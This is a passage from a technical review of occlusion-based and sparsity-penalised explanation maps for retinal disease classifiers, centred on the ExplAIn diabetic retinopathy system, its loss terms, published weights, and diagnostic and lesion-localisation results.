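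Redundant lesions are a practical problem in retinal photographs. González-Gonzalo, Liefers and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative augmentation of visual evidence for weakly-supervised lesion localization*, note that maps computed from a trained classifier tend to show only the most significant regions and miss other lesions. Their software computes a map, paints over the marked spots using the surrounding tissue, and runs the classifier again. It repeats this until the classifier no longer classifies the eye as needing referral, up to a limit of 20 rounds. The method doesn't retrain the classifier or penalize area. In the two-lesion eye, the procedure would go on to the second lesion even though painting over the first hardly changed the score.

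They checked the maps against lesions that experts had outlined, for diabetic retinopathy and for age-related macular degeneration. Averaged over several classifiers and mapping methods, the repeated maps scored 11.2% higher in relative terms than the single-round maps on a measure of how many lesions a map finds for a limited number of false alarms. The stopping rule can end the procedure while microaneurysms are still visible and unmarked, because an eye counts as referable only from the moderate grade upwards.

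### Limits other than a price per pixel

A designer can also limit the map's total area directly. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, train a separate network to produce one mask per class for a classifier that stays fixed. They observe that a mask of 1 everywhere would minimise their other loss terms. Besides the mean-area penalty, they set a minimum area $a$ and a maximum area $b$:

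1. Sort the mask's pixel values from highest to lowest.
2. Penalise the mask if the values in the top fraction $a$ fall short of 1.
3. Penalise it if any values beyond the top fraction $b$ are above 0.

If the minimum mask area is 5% and the maximum is 30%, for example, then on a 100-pixel image the mask's five highest values should be 1 and its 70 lowest should be 0. These bounds rule out both an empty mask and one that covers the whole image. Stalder and colleagues apply them only to classes that are present in the image. A retinal system would need the same exception, because the correct mask for a healthy eye is empty.

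*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) uses a hard cap on the number of marked pixels to explain an already trained classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal vessels in premature infants. At each step of the search, it keeps the highest mask values, up to a fixed number of pixels, and sets the rest to zero. This is an L0 limit, which restricts the number of marked pixels rather than the sum of their mask values.

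A cap avoids the two-lesion trap. If the map can cover up to 2% of the image without penalty, hiding the first lesion lowers the loss, and hiding the second lowers it further. But the designer has to know the right area in advance. In an eye with one lesion, the same cap lets the map cover another 1% of the image anywhere, and in an eye with dozens of haemorrhages the cap may be too small. Bounds that allow a range of areas, like those of Stalder and colleagues, reduce this problem, but a 5% minimum would still force a map to mark a lot of healthy tissue around a single microaneurysm.

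Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, penalise both extremes with one formula. Their system, ADIOS, trains an image encoder without labels. One network hides parts of a picture, and the encoder tries to represent the altered picture as it represented the original. The hiding network makes several masks at once, whose values at each pixel add up to 1, and it could cheat by letting one mask hide everything while the others hide nothing. The penalty on a mask with mean value $\bar m$ is

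$$p = \frac{1}{\sin(\pi \bar m)}$$

The ADIOS penalty is lowest, at 1, when the mask covers half the picture. It rises to 3.2 at 10% coverage and about 32 at 1%, and goes to infinity as the mask approaches all zeros or all ones. This suits ADIOS, which is meant to hide whole objects, but in a retinal system it would discourage maps that mark only small lesions and penalise a correct empty map without limit.

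Formby and colleagues control the distribution of mask values to prevent dimming. They fit a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1) to each mask and penalise the fitted curve's divergence from a target curve with most of its weight near 0 and 1. The target's mean is about 0.29, so the penalty pulls every mask's average towards that value, whatever the picture contains.

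Limits on area don't constrain the shape of the map. A map could break up a lesion by marking scattered pixels across it, which uses less area than covering it. Sunger, Stalder and Formby and their colleagues all add a smoothness penalty based on differences between neighbouring pixels. The first two groups sum the absolute differences, so a solid block of 10 by 10 marked pixels adds 40 units to the penalty, while 100 isolated pixels add 400. The penalty produces cleaner maps, but it also penalises marking many tiny lesions more than marking one large lesion of the same total area.

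### Whether a smaller map is a better explanation

All these penalties are based on the assumption that, if two maps bring the disease score equally low, the smaller one is the better explanation. This is reasonable for microaneurysms because they are tiny, they have clear edges, and the tissue between them is healthy, so extra marked area is mostly error.

The sparsity penalty works less well for findings that doctors define by number and spread. For example, when the model that applies the ICDR scale perfectly grades an eye with 84 haemorrhages, hiding any one of them lowers the grade from severe to moderate. This reduces the occlusion loss enough to justify marking that haemorrhage on the map. Hiding more has no further effect until the last haemorrhage is hidden, because the grade stays moderate. A search that adds lesions one at a time therefore stops after marking one haemorrhage out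 of 84, at any positive penalty weight. A real network's scores would change more gradually, but the penalty would still favour a partial map.

A map of that one necessary region would mislead an ophthalmologist, because the eye is graded severe for haemorrhages all over the retina. Even if a full map lowers the loss enough to outweigh the penalty, the sparsity term still penalizes the map for showing how widely the lesions are spread, which the scale counts as part of the evidence.

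The sparsity penalty can keep the map from marking diffuse disease in full. A squared score can't exceed 1, so hiding a finding can lower the loss by at most $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, fully marking a finding that covers more than 10% of the image always adds more to the loss than hiding it removes, however much the model relies on the finding. The map may then stay empty or cover just enough of the finding to change the answer. By contrast, a microaneurysm of 25 pixels in a 448 by 448 photograph would remain worth marking until $\gamma$ reached about 800.

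A small map would misrepresent retinopathy of prematurity, because doctors judge its severity by how thick and winding the vessels are, and vessels run across the whole retina. Sunger and colleagues use images that show only the vessels and let the map keep up to half of the vessel pixels. They report that the stretches it marked were thicker and more winding than those marked by competing methods, although neither property was part of the objective. The comparison, on 100 test images, measures agreement with doctors' criteria, so it is evidence of localisation more than of faithfulness. Still, combining a loose limit on map size with knowledge of the anatomy seems to work for this disease.

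Formby and colleagues are more cautious about their own method. They say its penalties suit classes distinguished by separate objects, and they list texture-based and visually diffuse patterns as a limitation.

### Choosing the weight

A designer can set $\gamma$ high for microaneurysms and low for diffuse disease, but still needs some way to tell a good value from a bad one.

Diagnostic accuracy is a poor measure for choosing $\gamma$, the weight of the sparsity penalty. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, choosing it by accuracy would have meant using no penalty. Quellec and colleagues call $\gamma$ the most critical of their weights. They set it by hand, although they used diagnostic performance to choose the other settings.

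A designer could also choose the weight by comparing maps with expert outlines. This takes few outlines because only one number is being tuned, and small outlined collections exist, such as the 89 retinal photographs that González-Gonzalo and colleagues used for diabetic retinopathy. But the available outlines may cover only some types of lesion, and the comparison rewards maps that locate lesions, whether or not the model uses them. In the hospital with the dusty lens, it would favour a weight that kept the map on the haemorrhages while the model went on using the smudge.

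The choice of score also matters when tuning $\gamma$. Stalder and colleagues tested several scores on everyday photographs in which people had outlined the objects. On mean overlap, a mask that marked the entire image scored 33.7%, ahead of Grad-CAM's 28.8%. (They scored the masks without a threshold, which lowers the scores of soft maps.) Another score combines a small mask area with the classifier's confidence in what remains visible, and a method that produces very small masks did better on it than the human outlines. Tuning $\gamma$ would therefore tend to favour large maps under the first score and small maps under the second.

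*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) describes a way to choose the sparsity penalty's weight separately for each image without any outlines. To explain a finished classifier, the method divides the image into 256 patches, hides random combinations of them in 1,023 altered copies, and records the classifier's score on each copy. It then fits a simple model that predicts the score based on which patches are visible, with a penalty that sets the effects of unimportant patches to zero. It tries 30 weights for the penalty, from the value at which every effect becomes zero down to a thousandth of that value, and keeps the one that gives the best predictions on copies held out from the fit.

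This ties the weight to the classifier's behaviour, so a map highlighting a smudge would score best if the classifier used the smudge. Hiding many patches at once also helps with redundant lesions, because both lesions will be hidden in some copies of the image. According to the paper, a drawback of sparsity here is that many patches receive exactly the same value, often zero, and can't be ranked against each other.

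Occlusion training can't use this cross-validation procedure directly, because the procedure compares several maps of one fixed classifier. In occlusion training, each value of $\gamma$ also changes the network. A designer who tries 30 values therefore has 30 different classifiers to compare, and the one whose map best predicts its own behaviour may not be the best at diagnosis.

Formby and colleagues conclude that the right sparsity can depend on the task and may need further tuning. They used the same target distribution for everyday photographs, lung CT, brain MRI and abdominal ultrasound. Ultrasound images have large black borders, and masking out the borders was enough to meet the sparsity target, so the mask often kept the central part of the scan without picking out anything in it.

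## A full system for diabetic retinopathy: ExplAIn

ExplAIn combines an occlusion loss, an all-zero revised target and a sparsity penalty in one network, and computes its diagnosis from the map that those penalties shape. Quellec and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in August 2020 and the final one in July 2021.

ExplAIn is meant to produce diagnoses that doctors and patients can follow. IDx-DR, the first AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised for detecting retinopathy, finds lesions first and works out the severity from them. An ophthalmologist can follow that process, but the developers have to know in advance which lesions matter. *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (Quellec, Lamard and colleagues, 2019) describes the same group's earlier system, an ensemble of convolutional networks that grades the photograph directly and computes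 a heatmap afterwards. The heatmap shows which pixels seem to matter, but not how they lead to the grade. ExplAIn derives the grade from lesions, as IDx-DR does, but it learns from image-level labels alone.

### From pixels to four labels

The network takes in a photograph $I$ of 448 by 448 pixels and processes it in five steps:

1. An encoder, which is a stack of filter layers, shrinks the photograph to a coarse grid of learned features. The final system uses EfficientNet-B5, one of a family of eight standard networks that run from B0 (the smallest) to B7.
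2. A decoder turns the features back into maps as large as the photograph. It combines features from several scales, so it has both fine detail and context to work with.
3. At each pixel, a softmax produces $M=6$ probabilities that add up to 1. Class 1 is background. The other five are foreground classes, and nobody decides beforehand what they stand for.
4. For each of the five foreground maps, the network keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the photograph, $z_m=\max_{x,y}P_{m,x,y}$.
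5. For each label $n$, a final layer multiplies these five values by positive weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a sigmoid to get a probability:

$$p_n=\sigma\Big(\sum_{m=2}^{6} w_{m,n}^2\,z_m+b_n\Big)$$

The weights in the formula are squares, so they cannot be negative. A stronger signal in any map can therefore only raise a label's probability, and every diagnosis is a sum of evidence for disease. This restriction applies only to the last layer, so something in the photograph can still count against disease if it makes the decoder weaken the signal in its maps.

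Quellec and colleagues considered using each map's average instead of its maximum. The average is proportional to the area that a map marks, so training would reward the decoder for marking more pixels in diseased eyes, whether or not those pixels were lesions. The maximum does not depend on area, and it takes only one pixel from each map, so at most five pixels feed directly into the diagnosis.

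### One diagnosis, worked through

After training, Quellec and colleagues compared the five foreground maps with lesions that experts had outlined, and gave each map a name. They also published the final layer's weights:

| Label | Map 2: false alarms | Map 3: haemorrhages | Map 4: exudates | Map 5: microaneurysms | Map 6: advanced disease | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least mild | 3.009 | 1.673 | 1.070 | 3.892 | 0.417 | −2.765 |
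| At least moderate | 1.288 | 2.024 | 3.159 | 2.417 | 0.915 | −4.024 |
| At least severe | 0.257 | 4.294 | 0.137 | 2.248 | 1.268 | −5.318 |
| Proliferative | 0.000 | 2.141 | 0.000 | 0.592 | 4.235 | −5.885 |

In an invented example, an eye's exudate map peaks at 0.9, its microaneurysm map peaks at 0.8 and its other three maps are at 0. For "at least moderate", the exudates contribute 0.9 × 3.159 = 2.84 and the microaneurysms contribute 0.8 × 2.417 = 1.93. Adding the bias of −4.02 gives 0.75, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.68. If the exudate map is at 0 instead, the sum is −2.09 and the probability is 0.11.

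The same arithmetic gives all four labels:

| Maps | At least mild | At least moderate | At least severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exudates 0.9, microaneurysms 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Microaneurysms 0.8 only | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Exudates 0.9 only | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| All maps at 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Without the exudates, the retinopathy looks mild, which is how an ophthalmologist would grade an eye with only microaneurysms. Without the microaneurysms, "at least moderate" becomes more probable than "at least mild", which is possible because the final layer doesn't force the four labels to be consistent. To choose a single grade, the software checks the labels from most to least severe and takes the first whose probability reaches a cut-off.

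Setting a map to 0 in the formula also differs from hiding the exudates in the photograph. If the photograph were altered, the encoder and decoder would recompute every map, and the microaneurysm map might change too.

To explain a diagnosis, the software can highlight the peak pixel of each map and list the products, here 2.84 for exudates and 1.93 for microaneurysms. The list ranks the findings by their contribution to the diagnosis, which a heatmap alone does not do. Once experts have named the maps, the software can turn the list for this eye into a sentence such as "The retinopathy is at least moderate, mainly because of exudates and partly because of microaneurysms."

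### What the weights reveal about the maps

The largest weight in each row mostly agrees with the ICDR scale. Microaneurysms have the largest weight for mild disease, exudates for moderate disease and haemorrhages for severe disease. Exudates have almost no weight for severe disease and none for proliferative disease, and the scale's criteria for those two grades do not include them. Quellec and colleagues did not program these associations into the network, so the agreement is good evidence that it found medically sensible categories.

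The evidence that map 6 marks new vessels is weaker. New vessels are not outlined in any of the outlined photographs, so nobody could check the map directly. Quellec and colleagues reason that proliferative disease appears as new vessels or as bleeding in front of the retina, and that map 6 should cover the vessels because map 3 probably covers the bleeding. They also noticed that in a few photographs map 6 responds to laser scars, which treatment for new vessels may have left. Such a scar can accompany advanced disease without being a lesion of it. A map that responds to both scars and new vessels may predict the grade well but mislead a doctor who assumes it marks only new vessels.

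Map 2 has no medical name. Quellec and colleagues think it gathers false alarms, pixels that look unusual for background but are irrelevant to the grade. The published weights don't fit this explanation well. For "at least mild", map 2 has a weight of 3.009, the second largest in the row. In an eye where map 2 peaks at 0.9 and every other map is at 0, the probability of "at least mild" is 0.49, compared with 0.06 when all the maps are at 0. If the map held no information, training would have tended to shrink that weight. The map more likely responds to something that goes with mild disease in these photographs, perhaps an early lesion that the experts did not outline, or an artefact.

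The names given to the maps are interpretations. In the first version of the paper, Quellec and colleagues matched microaneurysms to map 6, and soft exudates and other advanced signs to map 5. The final version matches microaneurysms to map 5 and advanced signs to map 6, and drops the claim that the maps separate soft exudates from hard ones. The published weights support the later names, since map 6 dominates the proliferative label and map 5 dominates the mild one.

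### Hiding the marked pixels, and a second head to judge the result

ExplAIn's explanation map is everything that is not background, $m=1-P_1$, which equals the sum of the five foreground probabilities at each pixel. The occluded image is therefore

$$\hat I = I\times P_1$$

with every colour channel of a pixel multiplied by the same background probability. The software applies no threshold.

Before any of this, the software estimates the local background in each colour channel of a photograph, using a wide blur, and subtracts it. If no later step shifts the pixel values, a hidden haemorrhage takes on the colour of the retina around it.

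ExplAIn classifies $\hat I$ with a second classification head, used only in training, instead of the layers that make the diagnosis. This auxiliary head takes the encoder's coarse grid of features, averages each feature over the grid, and computes each of four probabilities from a weighted sum of the averages, with no decoder or maps. The occlusion loss penalises the auxiliary head's output on $\hat I$.

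Quellec and colleagues call for an independent branch because, if the penalty acted on the diagnosing head, training could lower the penalty by changing the whole classifier, when the aim was to improve the background map. Kweon and colleagues' results with photographs of everyday objects support this choice, since their partial target helped only when a separate, fixed classifier scored the occluded pictures.

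The independence is only partial, because the auxiliary head shares the encoder. Quellec and colleagues consider this safe because they assume that lesions are separated from background mostly in the decoder. Sharing the encoder also takes much less computation in training than running a second complete network. But the encoder supplies the features for the real diagnosis too, and a penalty on the auxiliary head's output can change those features. The penalty is also never computed from the diagnosing head's output on an occluded photograph, which limits what a low occlusion loss can guarantee about the diagnosis.

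### The four losses

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L=L_{\text{primary}}+\alpha L_{\text{auxiliary}}+\beta L_{\text{occlusion}}+\gamma L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

with $\alpha=\beta=\gamma=0.1$.

| Loss | Network parts | Image | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Encoder, decoder, diagnosing head | Original | Cross-entropy against the experts' labels |
| Auxiliary | Encoder, auxiliary head | Original | Cross-entropy against the experts' labels |
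| Occlusion | Encoder, auxiliary head | Occluded | Mean of the four squared probabilities |
| Sparsity | Encoder, decoder | Original | Mean value of $1-P_1$ over all pixels |

The auxiliary loss makes the occlusion loss meaningful. Without it, the auxiliary head could achieve a perfect occlusion loss by classifying every photograph as healthy, even if the map hid nothing. Because the auxiliary loss trains the head to detect disease in the original photographs, the head's output on $\hat I$ carries some information about what the map has hidden.

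Quellec and colleagues write that the sparsity loss competes by design with both the occlusion loss and the primary loss, which penalises an empty map.

The ExplAIn paper argues that the primary and auxiliary losses don't compete, because both train the encoder to register signs of disease, and that the occlusion loss has no reason to compete with either. It also expects the auxiliary loss to be independent of sparsity as long as the decoder does the separating. This gives the shared encoder another advantage. If the maps become too sparse early in training, the primary loss gives the encoder little useful signal, but the auxiliary loss keeps training it until the maps recover.

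With the published weights, a map can mark much more than the lesions and still lower the total loss. Suppose the auxiliary head gives 0.9 for every label that an eye really has and 0 for the rest. A mild eye has one of the four labels, so the mean of the squared outputs is 0.81 / 4, or about 0.20. Hiding all the evidence lowers the total loss by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020, and marking a fraction $a$ of the photograph adds $0.1a$. Marking the whole photograph adds 0.1, more than the 0.020 it removes, so the penalty excludes that solution. But a map that covers 15% of the photograph still lowers the total, although a 25-pixel microaneurysm covers only about 0.012%. For a proliferative eye, which has all four labels, the map can cover up to 81% of the photograph before the total rises.

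### How the maps took shape

The first version of the paper describes how the five foreground maps developed during training. At first the network used only one map and left the rest at zero, so it did little more than separate lesions from background. It then began to divide each large marked object into parts, such as centre, north, south, east and west, and gave each part its own map. A large lesion or cluster therefore produced a strong response in every map and counted for more in the diagnosis. Later, the maps came to represent types of lesion, which are more useful for grading than size.

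This middle stage addresses a limitation of taking a maximum, which doesn't capture the number or spread of haemorrhages, though a grade of severe can depend on both. Quellec and colleagues saw several workarounds emerge during training, including one map per quadrant and maps that ignored isolated lesions in favour of large clusters. In the final network, which used neither, pixel values tend to rise with the number of abnormalities and their spread across the retina.

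So the value at a single haemorrhage partly reflects haemorrhages elsewhere in the photograph, which is possible because each pixel's features draw on a wide area. The final sum is simple, but the numbers that go into it depend on an assessment of the whole eye, which an explanation that highlights one peak pixel doesn't show. For an eye with severe retinopathy, a doctor should look at the full haemorrhage map, which Quellec and colleagues report detects most of the individual lesions.

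### How well it diagnoses

The training and validation data came from two screening programmes. OPHDIAT, a network of 40 screening centres in and around Paris, supplied 610,748 photographs of 275,236 eyes. EyePACS, a programme based mainly in California, supplied 88,702 photographs, one per eye. One human reader had graded each eye. The team used 90% of the eyes for training and the rest for validation.

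Each label in OPHDIAT applies to an eye rather than to individual photographs. Most eyes have about two photographs, and a lesion may be visible in only one of them. At the start of each pass through the data, the software therefore selected, for each eye, the photograph with the highest sum of predicted probabilities and trained on that one.

The main test used 21,576 OPHDIAT photographs of 9,734 eyes, from 4,996 patients who did not appear in the training data. Two ophthalmologists had graded each eye, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Quellec and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen eye with the label higher than a randomly chosen eye without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

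The 2019 ensemble had been tested on the same number of double-read OPHDIAT eyes, and its paper gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Label | ExplAIn | Earlier ensemble | 95% interval for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least mild | 0.9682 | 0.9702 | 0.965–0.975 |
| At least moderate | 0.9939 | 0.9859 | 0.981–0.991 |
| At least severe | 0.9978 | 0.9969 | 0.996–0.998 |
| Proliferative | 0.9945 | 0.9969 | 0.995–0.999 |

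ExplAIn's gain on "at least moderate" is the only sizeable difference, and it falls outside the ensemble's interval. A gain is also most useful there, because screening programmes commonly refer patients from the moderate grade upwards. The small loss on proliferative disease may be noise. According to Quellec and colleagues, about 0.6% of OPHDIAT's screenings find proliferative disease. If the test eyes follow that rate, fewer than 60 of them have it.

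Quellec and colleagues conclude that the explanations do not reduce diagnostic performance. The table supports this for the system as a whole, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. ExplAIn was also trained on the EyePACS photographs and used a newer, more efficient type of network. An ordinary EfficientNet-B5 trained on the same photographs might have done better than both systems. On the other hand, ExplAIn was at a disadvantage because it is a single network and was compared with an ensemble. When the team combined eight versions of ExplAIn with encoders B0 to B7, the AUC for proliferative disease rose from 0.9945 to 0.9958 and the other three AUCs hardly changed. They kept the single network because a combination is harder to explain.

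They also report a large improvement at one cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a model flags, and specificity is the share of eyes without the label that it does not flag. With the cut-off low enough to flag every eye with at least moderate disease (100% sensitivity), specificity was 12.5% for the ensemble and 88.1% for ExplAIn. The lowest-scoring diseased eye alone determines this cut-off, so one difficult or wrongly graded eye could account for much of the ensemble's low specificity. The AUC is therefore the safer comparison.

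When ExplAIn assigned one of the five grades, its grade matched the experts' for 93.9% of the OPHDIAT test eyes. This figure is less impressive because roughly three-quarters of OPHDIAT's patients have no retinopathy. Quadratic weighted kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement and penalises each error by the square of its distance in grades, so mistaking a healthy eye for a proliferative one counts 16 times as much as an error of one grade. ExplAIn's kappa was 0.894, where 1 is perfect agreement.

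Quellec and colleagues then tested the same model, without any retraining, on photographs from other countries:

| Test set | Size | Accuracy | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPHDIAT, France | 9,734 eyes | 0.939 | 0.894 |
| IDRiD, India | 103 photographs | 0.748 | 0.867 |
| DeepDR, China | 200 eyes | 0.730 | 0.924 |

IDRiD, the Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset, comes from a public competition. ExplAIn matched the best entry's accuracy of 0.75 without training on IDRiD photographs, which the competitors could do. The next best entry reached 0.59. With 103 photographs, each counts for about one percentage point of accuracy, but a 16-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. ExplAIn's kappa on DeepDR is slightly above the best entry in that competition, at 0.9215, but the competitors were tested on different photographs, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

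Accuracy falls by about 20 points outside France, but kappa stays high, so most of the errors are between neighbouring grades. Quellec and colleagues suggest that the drop may come from differences in the mix of grades, the readers, the patients and the cameras. The good results somewhat surprised them. They tentatively suggest that the occlusion method acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, because a sparse map encourages the network to look for local patterns.

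### How well it finds the lesions

IDRiD also includes photographs in which experts outlined microaneurysms, haemorrhages, soft exudates and hard exudates pixel by pixel. Quellec and colleagues used 143 of these photographs to measure localisation, again without training on them.

The ExplAIn paper compares ExplAIn with two systems that learn from class activation maps (CAMs). One, called ExplAIn-CAM in the paper's first version, is a variant of ExplAIn whose foreground map learns to match the auxiliary head's CAMs, with no occlusion test in training. The other, Reliable Region Mining (RRM), is an existing segmentation method that also learns outlines from CAMs but does not use the outlines for its diagnosis.

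Two measures give very different impressions of the results. One is the AUC again, applied to pixels instead of eyes. The other is average precision, which summarises precision (the share of marked pixels that lie inside an expert's outline) over all levels of recall (the share of outlined pixels that the map marks). Quellec and colleagues printed both in the first version of the paper:

| System | Encoder | Average precision | Pixel AUC, all lesions together |
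|---|---|---|---|
| ExplAIn (final choice) | B5 | 0.186 | 0.845 |
| ExplAIn | B1 | 0.153 | 0.904 |
| ExplAIn-CAM | B1 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| RRM | B2 | 0.020 | 0.726 |

The same maps have an AUC of 0.845 but an average precision of only 0.186, because lesions are so small that even a modest rate of false alarms marks far more healthy pixels than lesion pixels. Suppose lesions cover 1% of a photograph, and a map marks 90% of the lesion pixels and 10% of the healthy ones. Only about 8% of the marked pixels would belong to a lesion.

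ExplAIn's precision is about nine times that of ExplAIn-CAM, a ratio Quellec and colleagues round to ten. Part of the difference comes from the final ExplAIn's larger encoder. When both models use the B1 encoder, the ratio is about seven. The two B1 models diagnose almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.9917 and 0.9918 for "at least moderate" retinopathy. How the map is learned therefore greatly affected localisation but hardly affected diagnosis.

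It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from hiding pixels. ExplAIn-CAM copies maps from a coarse grid whose cells are much larger than a microaneurysm, while the occlusion loss acts on every pixel of the photograph. The comparison therefore changes both the kind of training signal and its resolution. Training ExplAIn with $\beta=0$ and everything else unchanged would show what the occlusion loss adds, but the paper's comparisons do not include this test.

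Quellec and colleagues acknowledge that the maps still over-segment, marking too much of the image, and that this is a bigger problem than missed lesions, though they believe the maps are precise enough to serve as explanations. That seems reasonable for pointing a doctor to the right part of the retina, but the maps are not precise enough for measuring or counting lesions. They also report that raising $\gamma$ improves precision without dramatically affecting the diagnosis, so a value above the chosen 0.1 would probably have produced better maps.

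The true precision is somewhat higher than the measured precision because IDRiD's experts outlined only four types of lesion. Pixels that correctly mark new vessels, for example, are counted as false positives. The size of this effect is unknown. *MAPLES-DR* (2024) adds anatomical and pathological labels to photographs from the public MESSIDOR collection, providing another set of expert annotations for testing later systems.

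### Where the method applies

Quellec and colleagues limit the method to binary and multilabel tasks because its all-zero target depends on background images. They think it could also work for tasks with exactly one class per image if the loss used a different formula and one of the classes meant "nothing visible".

ExplAIn's developers expect it to be most useful for problems where doctors do not yet know what to look for, such as predicting how a disease will progress. A system like IDx-DR cannot help there because its designers must specify which lesions it detects, while ExplAIn's maps might reveal new markers. But the maps were easier to check for retinopathy because researchers could compare them with expert outlines and a published scale. Even so, one of the five maps, map 2, ended up with a large weight and no clear meaning. For a new disease, every map would start out equally unclear,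 and researchers would need separate experiments to tell a new marker from an artefact.

Work on learning lesions from image-level labels has continued. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), a survey, includes ExplAIn and emphasises that its lesion categories emerge without supervision. Like ExplAIn, *TWLR* (2025) combines weakly supervised lesion localisation with retinopathy grading, but it uses text to guide the localisation and estimates severity by regression.

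## What a low occlusion loss shows about the use of the marked region

When a model reaches a low occlusion loss, its developers would like to conclude that it bases its diagnosis on the regions it marks. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The output changed when the software hid the marked region.
2. It changed in the network that makes the diagnosis.
3. It changed because evidence disappeared, and not because the picture now had a hole in it.
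4. Every part of the marked region contributed to the change.
5. The same holds for patients outside the training data.

The premise about the hole concerns how damage to an image affects a network's output. The other premises can fail even when the damage itself has no effect.

### A low score without a change

The occlusion loss measures only the output on the altered image, so it can be low even when the output hasn't changed. If the model misses the disease in an eye, its output is low before and after occlusion, and an empty map gets a perfect loss. Healthy eyes, which make up most of a screening programme's photographs, also get a low loss with an empty map.

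Suppose 75% of the eyes are healthy, with all outputs at 0, and the rest have mild retinopathy. With the mean squared loss that ExplAIn uses, the average loss over all eyes could be as low as 0.02 even if the model still gives "at least mild" a probability of 0.57 in every diseased eye after the software has hidden the marked region.

A tester can easily check this premise by taking only the diseased eyes that the model correctly flags and counting how often hiding the marked region lowers the score below the cut-off for a diagnosis. The cut-off matters because even a large fall in the score, such as from 0.9 to 0.3, would not change the decision in a programme that refers patients at 0.2 or above.

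### When the diagnosing network scores the occluded image

In GAIN, the same network classifies the original photograph and scores the occluded one, so the loss tests the right network. However, the network can lower the loss either by marking the evidence it missed or by losing the ability to detect that evidence.

In an invented example, many eyes have both haemorrhages and cotton wool spots, and the map covers only the haemorrhages. When the haemorrhages are hidden, the cotton wool spots keep the score for "at least moderate" at 0.8. If the network stops responding to cotton wool spots, the score on the occluded image falls to 0.1. The network can still diagnose the original photograph as well as before, because the haemorrhages are visible there. Its diagnoses get worse only for eyes that have cotton wool spots but no haemorrhages.

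With a squared loss on this one label and a weight $\beta$ of 0.1, blindness saves

$$0.1\times(0.8^2-0.1^2)=0.063$$

for each eye with both kinds of lesion. For each eye with the spots alone, it raises the cross-entropy by $\log(0.8/0.1)$, or about 2.08. Blindness therefore lowers the total loss if eyes with both outnumber eyes with spots alone by more than 33 to 1. With $\beta=1$, a ratio of 3.3 to 1 is enough.

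Marking the spots would usually add even less to the loss. If they cover 1% of the photograph and the sparsity weight is 0.1, marking them adds only 0.001. But training adjusts the map and the model's response to the spots at the same time, and once the model stops responding to the spots, the occlusion loss no longer trains the map to mark them.

A network that has stopped using other evidence in this way does base its diagnosis on what it marks, as the developers concluded. But it is a worse diagnostic tool, and its overall accuracy may barely fall, because patients with cotton wool spots alone are assumed to be rare. A developer could check for this problem by training the same network with $\beta=0$ and comparing how often the two versions detect each kind of lesion when it appears alone.

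### When an auxiliary head scores it

Quellec and colleagues applied the occlusion loss to an auxiliary head so that the penalty would not alter the whole classifier. This reduces the pressure on the classifier to ignore evidence outside the marked region, although the shared encoder can still change. However, a low loss then describes the auxiliary head, which does not produce the diagnosis.

The two heads can easily respond differently to a small leftover lesion. The auxiliary head averages each feature over a coarse grid, which would typically have 14 by 14 cells for a 448-pixel photograph. A lesion that raises a feature from 0 to 1 in a single cell therefore raises the average by only 0.005. The diagnosing head takes the highest value in each of its maps, so one strongly marked pixel contributes its full value. Training can give the auxiliary head large weights to compensate, but the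 loss does not guarantee that it will detect everything the diagnosing head detects.

A tester can close this gap after training by running the diagnosing head on the occluded photographs, which takes one extra run per photograph. If the diagnosing head also drops its diagnosis, the change has occurred in that head, as intended.

### When an adversary scores it

A network trained only on whole photographs may fail to use the evidence that remains when the marked region is hidden, because it never had to rely on that evidence. Stammes and colleagues avoid this in their method, end-to-end adversarial erasing, by training the adversary on pictures with the marked objects erased. They alternate between training the adversary and training the localiser, which produces the maps, for 200 steps each. A sparsity penalty keeps the localiser from erasing everything.

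Ignoring evidence does not help the localiser here, because the adversary has its own weights. The localiser can lower the adversary's score only by changing what it hides.

Stammes and colleagues varied the weight of the adversarial term and compared the resulting maps with human outlines on PASCAL VOC 2012, averaging the results over six runs.

| Weight of the adversarial term | Mean overlap | Precision | Recall |
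|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.01 | 42.5% | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| 0.05 | 43.9% | 54.8% | 68.1% |
| 0.1 | 42.9% | 52.7% | 69.3% |

Giving the adversarial term more weight makes the maps cover more of each object (higher recall), but a smaller share of the area they mark belongs to the object (lower precision). Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced precision by more than the gain in recall could offset.

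Researchers had already tried the same idea on text. Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, built a system in which a generator selects a few words from a review and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. They added a complement predictor, which tries to classify the review from the words left over. If $L_p$ is the predictor's loss and $L_c$ the complement predictor's, the generator pays a penalty of

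$$\max(L_p-L_c+h,\;0)$$

The penalty reaches zero only when the leftover words predict the label worse than the selected words do, by a margin $h$. The formula requires only this gap and sets no revised target, so it would also suit a task without a healthy class.

Yu and colleagues tested it on sentences about the appearance of beers, which the system had to classify as positive or negative after selecting about eight words. For the versions trained without a complement predictor, they trained one afterwards to see how well it could predict the classification from the unselected words.

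| System | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and predictor | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same with a complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Generator that guesses the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same with a complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |
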